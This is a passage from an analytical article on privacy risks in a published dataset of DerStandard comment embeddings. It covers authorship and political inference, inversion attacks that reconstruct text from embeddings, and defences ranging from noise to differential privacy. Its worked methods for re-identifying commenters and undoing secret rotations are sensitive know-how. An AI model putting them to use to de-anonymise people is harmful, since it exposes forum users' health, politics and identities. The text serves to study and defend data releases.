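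Politics may be easier to infer, because the 14,817 published faction labels can serve as training examples. Anyone could train a program to predict the label from the embeddings of an account's comments, then apply it to the more than 70,000 unlabelled accounts that have written over ten comments each. This would be a reasonable way to study polarisation, but it would also assign a likely political camp to tens of thousands of people. The labels came from votes alone, so the accuracy of the predictions would depend on how much the factions differ in what they write about.

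### Who wrote it

A text can also reveal its writer through style or favourite subjects. Song and Raghunathan tested whether a writer can still be identified from embeddings. They took sentences from books by 100 to 800 authors, trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of 10 to 50 sentences per author, and tested it on 250 other sentences per author. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of sentences for which the right author was among the classifier's five best guesses. Random guessing would score 5% with 100 authors and 0.6% with 800.

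The best encoders improved on earlier methods of recognising authors, and on encoders trained in other ways, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They were trained contrastively. In contrastive training, an encoder sees pairs of texts that belong together, such as consecutive sentences from a book, and learns to give them similar embeddings and to separate them from unrelated texts. Consecutive sentences in a book normally have the same author, so an encoder can learn something about authorship without being trained to identify authors.

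The result is less clear-cut than it sounds, because sentences from the same book also share characters, places and a plot. A classifier that recognises a detective's name has identified the book more than the author's style. Similarly, it could recognise a forum user who writes only about cycle lanes, but would fail if she changed the subject. DerStandard's encoder was also trained contrastively, but mostly on other kinds of pairs, such as questions and answers, so it may have learned less about authors.

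DerStandard has hundreds of times as many accounts as the experiment had authors, but an attacker also has more text for each. Suppose someone writes a blog under her own name, and an attacker compares its style and subjects with one hashed account. If each of the account's comments on average makes it 1.1 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, that she is the writer, then after m comments the odds have grown by a factor of

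1.1^m

After about 130 comments, this exceeds 248,000, enough to give one candidate among all the forum's users an even chance of being the right match. An average account has about 280 comments. The calculation overstates the attacker's evidence because it treats each comment as independent, when 50 comments about cycle lanes reveal little more than ten. The factor of 1.1 is also invented. But the calculation shows how weak clues from individual embeddings can add up to strong evidence when a stable hash links hundreds of comments.

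The dataset protects people who had closed their accounts by omitting the hash from their roughly 6 million comments, but the same clues might partly undo that protection. If embeddings reveal enough about style and subject, a program could group some of these comments by writer. This might be possible for someone who posted long comments about one obscure subject every day, though it would be hopeless for someone who wrote a handful of short replies.

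### The two claims about DerStandard's embeddings

Fraxanet and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers have sometimes inferred names, sensitive information or short phrases from embeddings, particularly when the encoder was known. They claim only that no published work has shown scalable, faithful, word-for-word reconstruction of full texts from embeddings like theirs, and that nobody can use their embeddings to re-identify users.

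The experiments closest to the first claim differ from DerStandard in at least one important way:

| Experiment | Encoders | Language | Length of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* | GTR-base, one from OpenAI, one from Mistral | English | 60 to 80 characters |
| *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* | GTR-base, one from OpenAI | English | About 16 to 128 tokens |
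| Zhu and colleagues | SimCSE, BGE, E5 | English | About 20 to 80 words in the length test |
| Yu and colleagues | mT5, E5, one from OpenAI | Seven languages, including German | Web passages |

None of these studies used KaLM, DerStandard's encoder. The only one that included German tested the attack on web passages, not comments, and gave the attacker very few known texts. Neither the 24.5% nor the 8.1% can therefore serve as an estimate for this forum. Results also differ a good deal between encoders. With the same attack on the same general instructions, the exact-match rate for OpenAI's encoder was more than twice that for GTR-base.

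The first claim is nevertheless too strong for short comments. Like KaLM, these encoders produce plain, fixed sentence embeddings, and researchers have recovered a substantial share of short texts exactly from them, with only a few corrections per text. The claim could still be right if KaLM or German made a large difference, but there is no particular reason to expect that. The claim is much more plausible for comments of several hundred characters, because Vec2text recovers few long texts exactly, although it may still reveal their subject.

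The number of comments at risk depends on how many are short, and the dataset's summary statistics don't include comment length. Even a small percentage would matter, since 1% of the archive is about 756,000 comments.

The team could measure the risk without releasing any text. If they still have the comments, they could train vec2text on German text with KaLM, attack the embeddings of 2,000 randomly chosen comments and publish the exact-match rate for each range of comment lengths. That sample would give the overall rate to within about two percentage points. They could also count how many comments have an embedding that no other comment shares, which would show how often candidate matching leads to a single row.

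The second claim is wrong as stated. Someone who has the text of a distinctive comment and knows who wrote it can use the embedding to find the row, and the row's hash leads to the commenter's other comments and votes. This doesn't require the salt, the timestamp or the article number. It also doesn't matter whether KaLM resists inversion, because the searcher already has the text. An embedding doesn't contain an account name, though, and a stranger with only the embeddings would struggle to name anyone.

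## Can embeddings be altered so that they stop leaking?

People have already downloaded the DerStandard embeddings, so it is too late to alter them. But a team planning a similar release could alter its embeddings before publishing them. This is hard to do well because researchers and attackers use embeddings in much the same way, by comparing them with the embeddings of other texts. A useful defence has to remove details that attackers need but researchers don't.

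### Adding noise

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every entry of the embedding. These numbers usually follow a bell curve (Gaussian noise), whose standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.

Small changes add up over 896 entries. If the embedding has length 1, a typical entry is only about 0.033, and the noise has a total length of about σ√896, or 30σ. The noise points in a random direction, which in so many dimensions is almost always nearly at a right angle to the embedding. By Pythagoras, the similarity between the original and the noisy version is therefore about

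1 / √(1 + 896σ²)

Adding noise of 0.01 leaves a similarity of 0.96, and adding noise of 0.1 leaves 0.32. The table shows these effects in the earlier invented example, where a colleague has saved the woman's comment about her hip operation and tries to find its row.

| Comment in the dataset | No noise | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the comment itself | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
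| B, the same with "knee" for "hip" | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| C, about hospital waiting lists | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| D, about football | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Typical random error | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Noise of 0.01 shrinks all the similarities proportionally and hardly changes their order, so the colleague would still find comment A. With noise of 0.1, he could no longer tell A from B, and a search of the whole archive would produce many false matches. But if he knew which article A was posted under, he could usually still distinguish it from the unrelated comments there.

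Noise works much better against vec2text, the attack that guesses a text and repeatedly corrects it. Morris and colleagues added noise to GTR-base embeddings and tested how well they still worked for search on 15 collections. A noise level of 0.01 made search only 2% worse but cut vec2text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* found the same pattern on five collections, and 0.01 was again the best compromise.

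But the researchers had trained vec2text only on clean embeddings. Noise moves the target embedding to a point that matches no text, so the corrector receives differences unlike any in its training data. An attacker who knew about the noise could train on noisy embeddings instead. BLEU also exaggerates the protection because it rewards correct phrases. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) attacked embeddings of 32-token Wikipedia passages with noise of 0.01 added. The BLEU score fell from 87 to 9 out of 100, but ROUGE-1, which counts single words, fell only from 97 to 44.

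ZSinvert uses a ready-made language model to propose texts and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. It is much less sensitive to noise because it only has to rank candidates, and noise of 0.01 barely affects the ranking. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) tested it on four encoders in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. They scored the reconstructions with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of reconstructed words that are right with the share of original words recovered.

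| Encoder | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 61.7 | 60.2 | 30.3 |
| GTE | 50.4 | 49.6 | 30.0 |
| GTE-Qwen | 53.0 | 54.3 | 37.8 |
| GTR | 52.3 | 53.8 | 32.2 |

Only noise at the 0.1 level weakened the attack severely, and Zhang and colleagues note that this much noise also makes the embeddings useless for search. Common words probably account for part of the remaining 30 points or so, but the study has no random baseline to show how much.

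Tasks simpler than search can tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues tested noise against ALGEN, their attack that needs only a few known texts, and trained classifiers on the same noisy embeddings. For one encoder, T5, noise of 0.05 cut the attack's ROUGE-L score on film reviews from 25 to 12, where random vectors scored 7. The classifier's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell only from 89.5% to 87.5%. Accuracy fell further on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. With an OpenAI encoder, the same noise cut it from 74.5% to 49.5%, not far above the 40.5% for random vectors. The team concluded that none of the defences they tested was effective. That is too harsh for a release intended only for sentiment analysis, but fair for a general research archive, whose users will want to do things that nobody has planned for.

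Noise also protects a single comment better than a whole account. Averaging the embeddings of 280 comments, about the number an average DerStandard account has, reduces noise of 0.1 to about 0.006. Averaging helps someone find out what one user writes about as much as it helps researchers study what groups of users write about.

### Rounding and shortening

Rounding removes detail without adding anything random. 8-bit rounding divides the range up to the largest entry into 127 equal steps and moves each entry to the nearest step. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* reports that this left search almost unchanged on five collections while reducing vec2text's BLEU score. The score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a collection of arguments, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on short Quora questions.

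The first drop is surprisingly large. If the largest entry is about 0.12, rounding moves each entry by only about 0.0003. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, noise of 0.001 apparently lowered vec2text's BLEU score by only 10%. (The paper gives the noise level as 0.1, but search collapses at that level, so the figure is almost certainly a misprint.) A few unusually large entries might explain the difference, since they would make the rounding steps coarser. Otherwise, the drop is better evidence that vec2text is brittle than that rounding removes much information.

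An 896-number embedding rounded to 8 bits per entry still has 7,168 bits, more than enough to encode a 32-token comment, which needs at most about 480. According to the reproduction study, an attacker who knows about the rounding could train on rounded embeddings. Rounding doesn't hinder candidate matching, because the colleague can round his own embedding in the same way.

A team could also publish fewer numbers per embedding. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the embeddings differ most and keeps only each embedding's position along those. This tends to preserve broad subjects and lose fine distinctions. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied PCA only to embeddings that its own defence had already changed, so its results don't show how well PCA works alone.

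A team would probably have to shrink the embeddings drastically to stop them leaking. Even 64 numbers at 8 bits each can hold 512 bits, in principle enough to encode a 32-token comment. Making a known comment hard to find would require shrinking them further still, since 27 bits are enough to give each of 75.6 million comments its own code. The embeddings would become much less useful to researchers long before that. If the team kept 64 directions chosen at random, the similarity of two unrelated comments would typically be off by about 1/√64, or 0.125. Choosing the directions with PCA would give better results on the forum's main subjects and worse results on rare ones.

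### Secret rotations

A rotation changes every number in an embedding but none of the similarities. The team would choose a secret table of numbers R, multiply every embedding by it and publish only the results. R counts as a rotation if RᵀR = I, where I is the table that leaves every embedding unchanged. (Strictly, this also allows mirror images, which work just as well.) For any two embeddings a and b,

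(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b

For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and (4, 3) to (−3, 4). The products still sum to 24 and both lengths are still 5, so the similarity is 0.96, as before.

Researchers could still group comments by subject or measure whether replies resemble the comments they answer, and they would get exactly the same results as with the original embeddings. They couldn't embed a sentence about rent control and search for similar comments unless the team rotated the sentence's embedding for them. The colleague couldn't search for the saved comment either, and vec2text would produce nonsense.

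An attacker who knows some of the texts can recover the rotation R, though they couldn't recover a long random salt this way. For each known text, they can compute the original embedding with the public encoder and find the rotated one in the file. R has 896 × 896 = 802,816 unknown entries, and each pair of embeddings gives 896 equations, so about 896 pairs are enough, as long as none of the original embeddings is a linear combination of the others. The calculation is the same least-squares fit that ALGEN uses, and an ordinary computer can do it in seconds.

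The attacker could easily collect 896 pairs on a newspaper forum. The 1,415 matches with One Million Posts would be enough. The live website has millions more comments, and a regular with a thousand comments of her own could recover the rotation from those alone.

Chen and colleagues tested two similar defences against ALGEN. Shuffling the entries, a simple kind of rotation or mirror image, reduced the ROUGE-L score for T5 embeddings from 42.9 to 35.3. Another linear transformation, originally designed as a watermark, reduced it to 39.4. Both left the classifier's accuracy unchanged but gave little protection.

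Multiplying all embeddings by one secret number is weaker still. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling every embedding to length 1, so they treat it as no defence. Using a different secret factor for each of the 896 positions would distort the similarities between embeddings, and an attacker who knew one of the texts could usually recover every factor by division.

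### Hiding the encoder's name

Withholding the encoder's name forces an attacker to work out which model was used. If there are a thousand plausible encoders, this adds about 10 bits of secrecy, compared with 128 for a good salt. The length of the embedding narrows the list, because many encoders produce 768 or 1,024 numbers and far fewer produce 896. One known comment is then enough to identify the encoder.

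A secret rotation wouldn't hide the encoder either. Rotation preserves the similarities between comments, so an attacker who knows several of the comments can look for the encoder that produces those similarities and then calculate the rotation. An encoder that nobody else can run is harder to attack, but ALGEN and vec2vec were designed for that case.

### Training a network to hide the words

A team could train a neural network to remove what an attacker needs from the embeddings and keep what a researcher needs, instead of blurring everything equally. In Eguard, a defence designed by Liu and colleagues, such a network turns each embedding into a new vector of the same length, which the team publishes in place of the original.

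The training has two goals. One is to keep the embeddings useful for chosen tasks, such as sentiment analysis. The other is to reduce the mutual information between the text x and the new embedding e′:

I(x; e′) = H(x) − H(x | e′)

H(x) is the uncertainty about the text before anyone sees the embedding, and H(x | e′) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information, which is zero if the embedding reveals nothing about the text. Nobody can compute it directly for real text, so the researchers convert the text into numbers with another network and estimate the mutual information from those. According to the paper, training reduces the mutual information, but the printed formulas would increase it, so anyone rebuilding Eguard would need to check the code.

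Eguard's reported results are strong. With T5 embeddings of film reviews, an attack based on the language model GPT-2 had an F1 score of 93.9 without protection and 4.8 with Eguard. Sentiment accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.8%. Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who had access to the defence. One trained on protected embeddings and reached an F1 score of about 6. Another trained a network to undo the protection and recovered less than 8% of the words.

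These are better tests than most defences get, but the GPT-2 attack generates its text in a single pass, without checking whether the result has the right embedding. Attacks that do check, such as vec2text and ZSinvert, might do better. The defence also worked noticeably worse on embeddings from an encoder it hadn't been trained on, so a team using KaLM would have to retrain the defence.

Eguard would probably do little against candidate matching. In one task, a program had to find the most similar question in a collection, and it succeeded 96.7% of the time with protected embeddings and 96.9% without protection. The colleague wants to do almost the same thing with his saved comment. He would need to run the protective network, but so would any researcher who wanted to search the archive for a new sentence.

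Feng and colleagues replace each document's embedding with the embeddings of questions that the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, and the database stores the embeddings of ten of them in random order. An attacker who inverts one of these embeddings recovers at best an invented question. Against vec2text, the average ROUGE-1 score was 27 out of 100, rising to 34 when the attacker knew the method. Search worked about as well as before for most collections.

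This suits a company that can keep the list linking questions to documents secret within its search system. A published research dataset has to include those links, because an embedding is of little use to researchers who don't know which comment, thread or user it belongs to. An attacker could then combine a document's ten questions, which together contained 48% to 80% of its words, depending on the collection.

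### Differential privacy

Adding noise of 0.01 to embeddings looked like a good defence against vec2text in 2023, but ZSinvert overcame it in 2025. An experiment can show only that the attacks it tested failed. Nobody can recall a dataset once it is released, so a guarantee that also covers future attacks would be far more valuable.

Differential privacy offers such a guarantee. It applies to a random procedure M that turns a dataset into something publishable. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible outputs O,

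Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

ε (epsilon) limits how much anyone can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks the data are equally likely to be D or D′. After seeing the output, he can be at most 52% sure with ε = 0.1, and at most 73% sure with ε = 1. With ε = 10 he could be 99.995% sure, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. These limits hold regardless of his method or computing power.

If a team publishes an embedding for each comment, it has to randomise each one separately. In this local form of differential privacy, the inequality must hold for any two comments the writer might have posted. That is very demanding, so researchers often use a weaker form, in which the limit is e^(ε × the distance between the two embeddings). Comments with similar embeddings are then harder to tell apart than comments on different subjects. With ε = 10, the limit in the invented example is about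 12 for "hip" and "knee", but about 300,000 for the hip operation and the football match.

One standard way to achieve this, the planar Laplace mechanism, adds noise with an average length of d/ε, where d is the number of entries in the embedding. With 896 entries and ε = 1, the noise would average 896 times the length of the embedding, making a single embedding useless.

Kim and colleagues therefore used much larger values when they tested the mechanism against Zero2Text, their training-free attack. They used medical texts and 1,536-entry embeddings from an OpenAI encoder. The similarities in the table follow from the noise formula.

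| ε per entry | Total ε | Expected similarity to the original | Zero2Text's ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 0.97 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 1,536 | 0.71 | 22.9 |
| 0.25 | 384 | 0.24 | 13.8 |
| Random baseline | None | Not applicable | 9.7 |

The attack by Kim and colleagues succeeded against differential privacy with a total ε of 384, which allows the odds between two comments at distance 1 to change by a factor of about 10¹⁶⁷. As expected mathematically, a guarantee this weak didn't protect anyone. Kim and colleagues conclude that differential privacy doesn't stop their attack, but their experiment doesn't show that an attack can defeat a strong guarantee.

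The results for ALGEN suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues used total values from 1 to 12 and concluded that the defence failed because the attack kept more than a quarter of its ROUGE-L score. But on the sentence-comparison texts, the attack scored between 11 and 13.5, about the same as the 12.4 for random vectors, so it recovered essentially nothing.

It is less clear how much this protection reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues report the same sentiment accuracy at ε = 12 as without noise, 89.5% for T5. That is hard to believe if the noise was 64 times as long as the embedding, as the formula implies. Liu and colleagues tested a defence of the same kind and found that sentiment accuracy fell from 94.3% to 54.6%, little better than chance.

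### One word, one comment or one user

A value of ε means little until the team states whether the two datasets being compared differ by a word, a comment or everything a user has written. That choice determines what the guarantee protects.

| What the guarantee covers | What it hides about the woman in Linz | What it may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One word | Whether she wrote "hip" or "knee" | That she complained about a postponed operation |
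| One comment | What that comment said | The subjects she returns to in other comments |
| One user | Everything she wrote, and whether she wrote at all | General facts about the forum |

Guarantees for single comments weaken as comments accumulate. If each of n comments has a guarantee of ε, the guarantee for the whole account is only

ε for the user ≤ n × ε for each comment

For someone with a thousand comments, a strong ε of 0.1 per comment adds up to 100. A tighter standard calculation lowers the total to about 27, if the team accepts a one-in-a-million probability that the limit fails. A limit of 27 still allows the odds to change by a factor of more than 100 billion. As with averaging, this happens because the noise differs from comment to comment while the person's illness and politics stay the same.

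If the values for each comment simply add up, the team would have to use 0.001 per comment to keep this user's total at 1, and the noise would be almost a million times as long as the embedding. The team could instead limit how many comments it publishes per user, or publish only averages over many users, where a modest amount of noise can protect each of them. Either choice would make a ten-year archive of individual comments much less useful.

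Even then, the guarantee would cover only the embeddings. The hash, timestamps and votes would be as exposed as before, so a guarantee for the user would have to include them in the same calculation.

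## Can embeddings stand in for text when AI is trained or tested?

Even unaltered embeddings can't replace text in the most common kind of AI training, because a language model learns by predicting the next token. After "My hip operation has been", it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Training then adjusts the model so that "postponed", the token that actually came next, gets a higher one. Over a whole text, training makes this sum as small as possible:

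−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i and p is the probability the model gave it. A model can learn from 32 predictions on a 32-token comment, but it has no tokens to predict when the file contains the comment's embedding instead of its text.

A developer could reconstruct the comments from their embeddings and train a model on the results. This would defeat the purpose of withholding the text, and the model would also learn the errors in the reconstructions.

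### Tasks that need only the embeddings

Many other programs take a list of numbers as input and don't need the text. These programs all work with DerStandard's embeddings, but with some loss.

| Task | What someone could do | What they lose without the text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Train a program to recognise a comment's topic | Reading the program's mistakes to see what went wrong |
| Topic clustering | Group comments by subject | Reading a few comments to name each group |
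| Search | Find comments close in meaning to a new sentence | Reading the results, or searching for an exact name |
| Recommendation | Predict which comments a user will vote up | Showing the user the comment |
| Removing near-duplicates | Drop comments with almost the same embedding | Checking whether they differ in an important word |
| Choosing training data | Pick a varied sample of comments | Training a language model on the sample |

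Fraxanet and colleagues suggest using the data for topic classification, search and clustering, and their finding that similarity falls with distance in a discussion supports this. But similarity varied a good deal between individual pairs of comments, so the embeddings are more reliable for studying thousands of comments than for comparing any two. The test also didn't separate replies that agree from replies that disagree, and the votes would be a better source for studying that.

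For the topic test, the team first subtracted the average embedding of 1.2 million random comments, because features that all the comments share, such as being in German on a newspaper forum, can make unrelated ones look alike. After this correction, comments on the same topic were more similar than comments on different topics. Comments about refugees resembled those about the Middle East, while comments about football and the Middle East were less alike than random pairs. Comments within broad categories, such as policy issues, were less similar to each other than those within narrow ones. Clusters for the narrow topics remained visible after the team reduced each embedding to 50 numbers, which kept only about 24% of the variance.

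A classifier also needs labelled examples. The newspaper's editors sorted articles into 25 broad topics and 1,722 narrow ones, so millions of comments already have topic labels, although a remark about football under an article on pensions gets the wrong one. To classify comments by anything else, such as whether they contain insults, a researcher would have to label other German text, embed it with KaLM and train the classifier on those embeddings. She couldn't read a sample of forum comments to check that the classifier works on them.

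Votes provide labels for recommendation, but about 77% of them are positive. A program that always predicted a plus would be right that often, so a researcher would have to show how much the embeddings improve on this baseline.

Removing near-duplicates is riskier, because embeddings can blur small but important differences. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) measured this in *SONAR* for an encoder they built at Meta. A program that compared embeddings to find a sentence's English translation failed 1.4% of the time on average across 200 languages. Adding decoys with a changed name, number or causal relation raised the failure rate to 15.2%. With the same decoys, two older encoders failed about 36% of the time. These figures don't transfer directly to KaLM or to comparisons within German, but they suggest that a program might delete a comment about a third postponement as a copy of one about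 a second.

Developers commonly use embeddings to choose training data. For translation systems, they embed huge numbers of web sentences, look for pairs in different languages with similar embeddings, and train on the text of those pairs. An outsider could use DerStandard's embeddings to choose 100,000 varied comments, but would get only their hashes. Only someone who had the text of the comments could train a language model on the selection.

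### Testing a chatbot

To test whether a chatbot can recognise sexist comments in Austrian German, a developer needs comments to show it, people's judgments of those comments, and a way to compare the chatbot's answers with the judgments. GERMS-AT, the published collection of labelled DerStandard comments, provides the comments and judgments. An ordinary chatbot can't take a KaLM embedding in place of a comment's text, and nobody can read an embedding to judge whether the comment was sexist.

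Label errors would also be hard to find. If someone had labelled "Wonderful, only the third postponement" as praise, a person reading the comment would notice the sarcasm, but a researcher with only the embedding would probably mark a model wrong for correctly classifying it as a complaint.

Developers can still use the embeddings for some tests. If a chatbot writes imitation forum comments, a developer can embed them with KaLM and check whether they cover the same range of subjects as the real ones. She can also use candidate matching to find out whether a model was trained on the test data, by embedding the training corpus and looking for close matches with the test set.

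All such results depend on the encoder, KaLM, as well as on the system being tested. If a classifier misses sarcasm, the classifier may be at fault, or KaLM may have discarded the clues. When a better encoder appears, only someone who has the original comments can embed them again. Translating the old embeddings with vec2vec wouldn't restore details that KaLM left out.

### Language models that read embeddings

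A language model can learn to take embeddings as input through an adapter, a small network that converts an embedding into the form the model uses for its own tokens. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and summaries of clinical trials. A user can give the model only the trials' embeddings and ask it to explain a trial in plain language or list five differences between two trials.

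Ondov's team needed about 190,000 original summaries with their embeddings to train the model. One training task was to reconstruct a full summary from its embedding. The team then embedded the reconstructions and compared them with the originals, finding an average similarity of 0.87. The best version of vec2text they tested scored 0.82, even though it received a separate embedding for each section. The summaries averaged 304 tokens, probably longer than most forum comments. But the score measures similarity in gist, so a reconstruction with the wrong dose or number of patients could still score high.

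*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) uses a similar adapter to measure how much information embeddings keep, by training a small language model to answer questions from them.

Someone could build an adapter for KaLM using any large collection of German text, then ask a chatbot what a DerStandard comment was about. This would make the dataset far more useful for testing AI, but it would also let anyone ask which illness a particular commenter had mentioned.

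### Language models that write from embeddings

Some models go further and learn from embeddings instead of tokens. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, built one at Meta that works as follows:

1. A program splits a document into sentences and breaks up those longer than 200 characters.
2. SONAR's encoder turns each sentence into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
3. The Large Concept Model (LCM) predicts the embedding of the next sentence from those before it.
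4. SONAR's decoder, a second network, turns the predicted embedding into words in any of 200 languages.

The encoder and decoder stay fixed while the LCM learns, so the basic training needs only embeddings. In the simplest version, it minimises the squared distance between the predicted embedding x̂ₙ and the true one xₙ:

‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖²

This works badly when a text could continue in several ways. If the next sentence is equally likely to have the embedding (1, 0) or (0, 1), the best prediction under this formula is (0.5, 0.5), which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. The team got better results with diffusion, in which the model starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into one plausible embedding.

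Barrault and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 142.4 billion sentences, about 1,900 times the number of comments in the DerStandard dataset. On XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, its summaries scored 23.7 on ROUGE-L, against 20.4 for a Llama model of similar size. But they scored only 0.68 out of 1 on an automatic fluency test, against 0.94 for Llama's. Barrault and colleagues suspect that such tests favour the style of ordinary language models, since human summaries also scored lower than those models' summaries on another collection. That can't explain the XSum result, because the human summaries in XSum scored 0.99.

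A researcher could train a similar model on DerStandard's threads, which contain 53.6 million replies, and have it predict the embedding of the next reply. That might be enough to study how discussions drift between subjects. To turn the predicted embeddings into text, the researcher would need a decoder for KaLM. This decoder would be an inversion model, and it could decode the embeddings of published comments as easily as the predicted ones.

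Morris's team reconstructed text from OpenAI's commercial embeddings. A year later, Barrault and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had shown how to do this with commercial embeddings such as Mistral's. Researchers have since recovered short texts exactly from Mistral's embeddings.

### Does useful mean reversible?

The SONAR paper compares several training goals, and its results show how an encoder's purpose affects what others can recover from its embeddings. The reconstruction scores below use a version of BLEU. Both these scores and the search errors are averages over 200 languages.

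| Training goal | Reconstruction score | Search errors | Search errors with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28.6 | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| Translation and copying the input | 94.6 | 15.9% | 65.7% |
| SONAR's final combination | 32.4 | 1.4% | 15.2% |
| The same embeddings with a better-trained decoder | 41.7 | 1.4% | 15.2% |

Training the encoder to preserve every word made reconstruction almost perfect but ruined search across languages. An encoder built for search is not necessarily safe, though. The last two rows use identical embeddings, so the lower score partly reflected a weak decoder. The scores are also averages, and results differ widely between languages. For English, Barrault's team measured 79.5, and 88.0 after training the decoder further on English text with noise added to the embeddings. In one of SONAR's published examples, the decoder rebuilt a 36-word sentence about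 a diabetes researcher with every name right and only three words changed.

Duquenne and colleagues point out that the decoder may fill in some of the missing words using language patterns learned in training. Numbers, links and identifiers are harder to guess from context. Barrault's team found that embeddings of text containing them were often among the most fragile, meaning that a small change to the embedding could produce a very different text.

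Newer encoders are improving at both tasks. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) halved the search errors of the best earlier encoders on 200 languages. Its decoder, working from one embedding per sentence, translated from 1,560 languages into English better than much larger language models. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* uses the same decoder to describe videos. Developers who want to generate text from embeddings have a strong reason to make them easier to decode.

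Even with a good decoder, training on embeddings alone seems to produce weaker writers. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, trained four kinds of model on simple stories and had GPT-4o grade 512 continuations from each. These are the scores for the largest models, of up to 900 million parameters:

| Model | What it learns to predict | Grammar | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
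| Ordinary language model | The next token | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| SONAR-LLM | The words of the next sentence, through SONAR's decoder | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| LCM with diffusion | The next sentence's embedding | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| LCM with squared distance | The next sentence's embedding | 2.1 | 1.3 |

SONAR-LLM predicts an embedding, passes it through the decoder and compares the result with the actual next sentence. Training it therefore requires the text, which a release like DerStandard's leaves out. The two models that could learn from embeddings alone did much worse. These were small models writing simple stories, so the gap might be narrower for larger ones, but the results don't suggest that embeddings are a good substitute for text. SONAR-LLM was also poor at reproducing exact details. When asked to find and repeat a number from a long text, a larger version succeeded 21.6% of the time, or 41% after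 further training that included the decoder.

Later models still predict concepts but have moved away from ready-made sentence embeddings. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes a model that computes its own concepts from ordinary tokens and uses those concepts to help predict the next token. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that restricts each predicted concept to a mixture of entries from a learned vocabulary, which limits how far predictions can drift. A file of KaLM embeddings contains no tokens, so it would be of little use for training the first model.

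### Replacing words with numbers

Replacing each word or token in a dataset with a number preserves the word order that language models need. Twitter did this in 2020 for a public contest to predict which tweets people would like, share or answer. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Ktena and colleagues, 2020) describes the data, which covered about 160 million possible interactions from one week, with more for testing. Twitter hashed the user and tweet identifiers and replaced the text with the token numbers used by the language model BERT.

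BERT's vocabulary is public. If it lists "my" as 2026, "hip" as 5099 and "operation" as 3169, anyone who finds those three numbers in a row can look up the words without guessing or training a model. The tweets remain readable, apart from details such as unusual characters, and searching for the words may lead to the tweet and its author. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that full reconstruction of the dataset is "possible (and likely)" and describe the coding as a way to discourage misuse. They argue that the tweets were public anyway.

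The token numbers preserve almost everything needed for AI training, because a language model converts text into token numbers before it does anything else. A developer could therefore train one directly on this file. The contest's baseline used a small neural network to process the token sequences.

Other parts of the design protected users better. A recommendation system needs examples of tweets that users didn't respond to, but a list of tweets they had seen and ignored would reveal private reading habits. The team instead sampled from all the tweets in a user's network that the user hadn't responded to, whether or not they had appeared on the user's screen. It also removed deleted tweets from the online dataset and required contestants to remove them from their copies, though this only worked if contestants complied.

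*A Large-Scale Rich Context Query and Recommendation Dataset in Online Knowledge-Sharing* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes ZhihuRec, a dataset from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The researchers hashed all identifiers and replaced every word in the questions, answers, topics and searches with a number, and they did not publish the vocabulary linking numbers to words. The dataset covers about 100 million occasions when the site showed an answer to one of 798,086 users, and 3.9 million searches. Encoding the words matters more here than it did for Twitter because the searches were never public.

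Nobody could try every possible code, since 50,000 words can be matched with 50,000 numbers in about 2⁷⁰⁸'⁰⁰⁰ ways. But each word always gets the same number, so the code preserves how often words occur and which ones occur together. The most common number probably stands for the most common word in Chinese, and an attacker can work down from there. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a formula for how much coded text is enough to leave only one sensible solution:

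U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the code, here about 708,000 bits. D is the redundancy per word, or how much less uncertain a word is in real text than in a random list. If a word picked at random from 50,000 carries 15.6 bits and a word in context carries 8, D is 7.6 and U is about 93,000 words. ZhihuRec has 554,976 answers, so it must contain far more words than U. The calculation assumes the words are in their original order, and it doesn't show that the solution is easy to find. Words that occur only once or twice, such as the name of a rare illness, could remain ambiguous.

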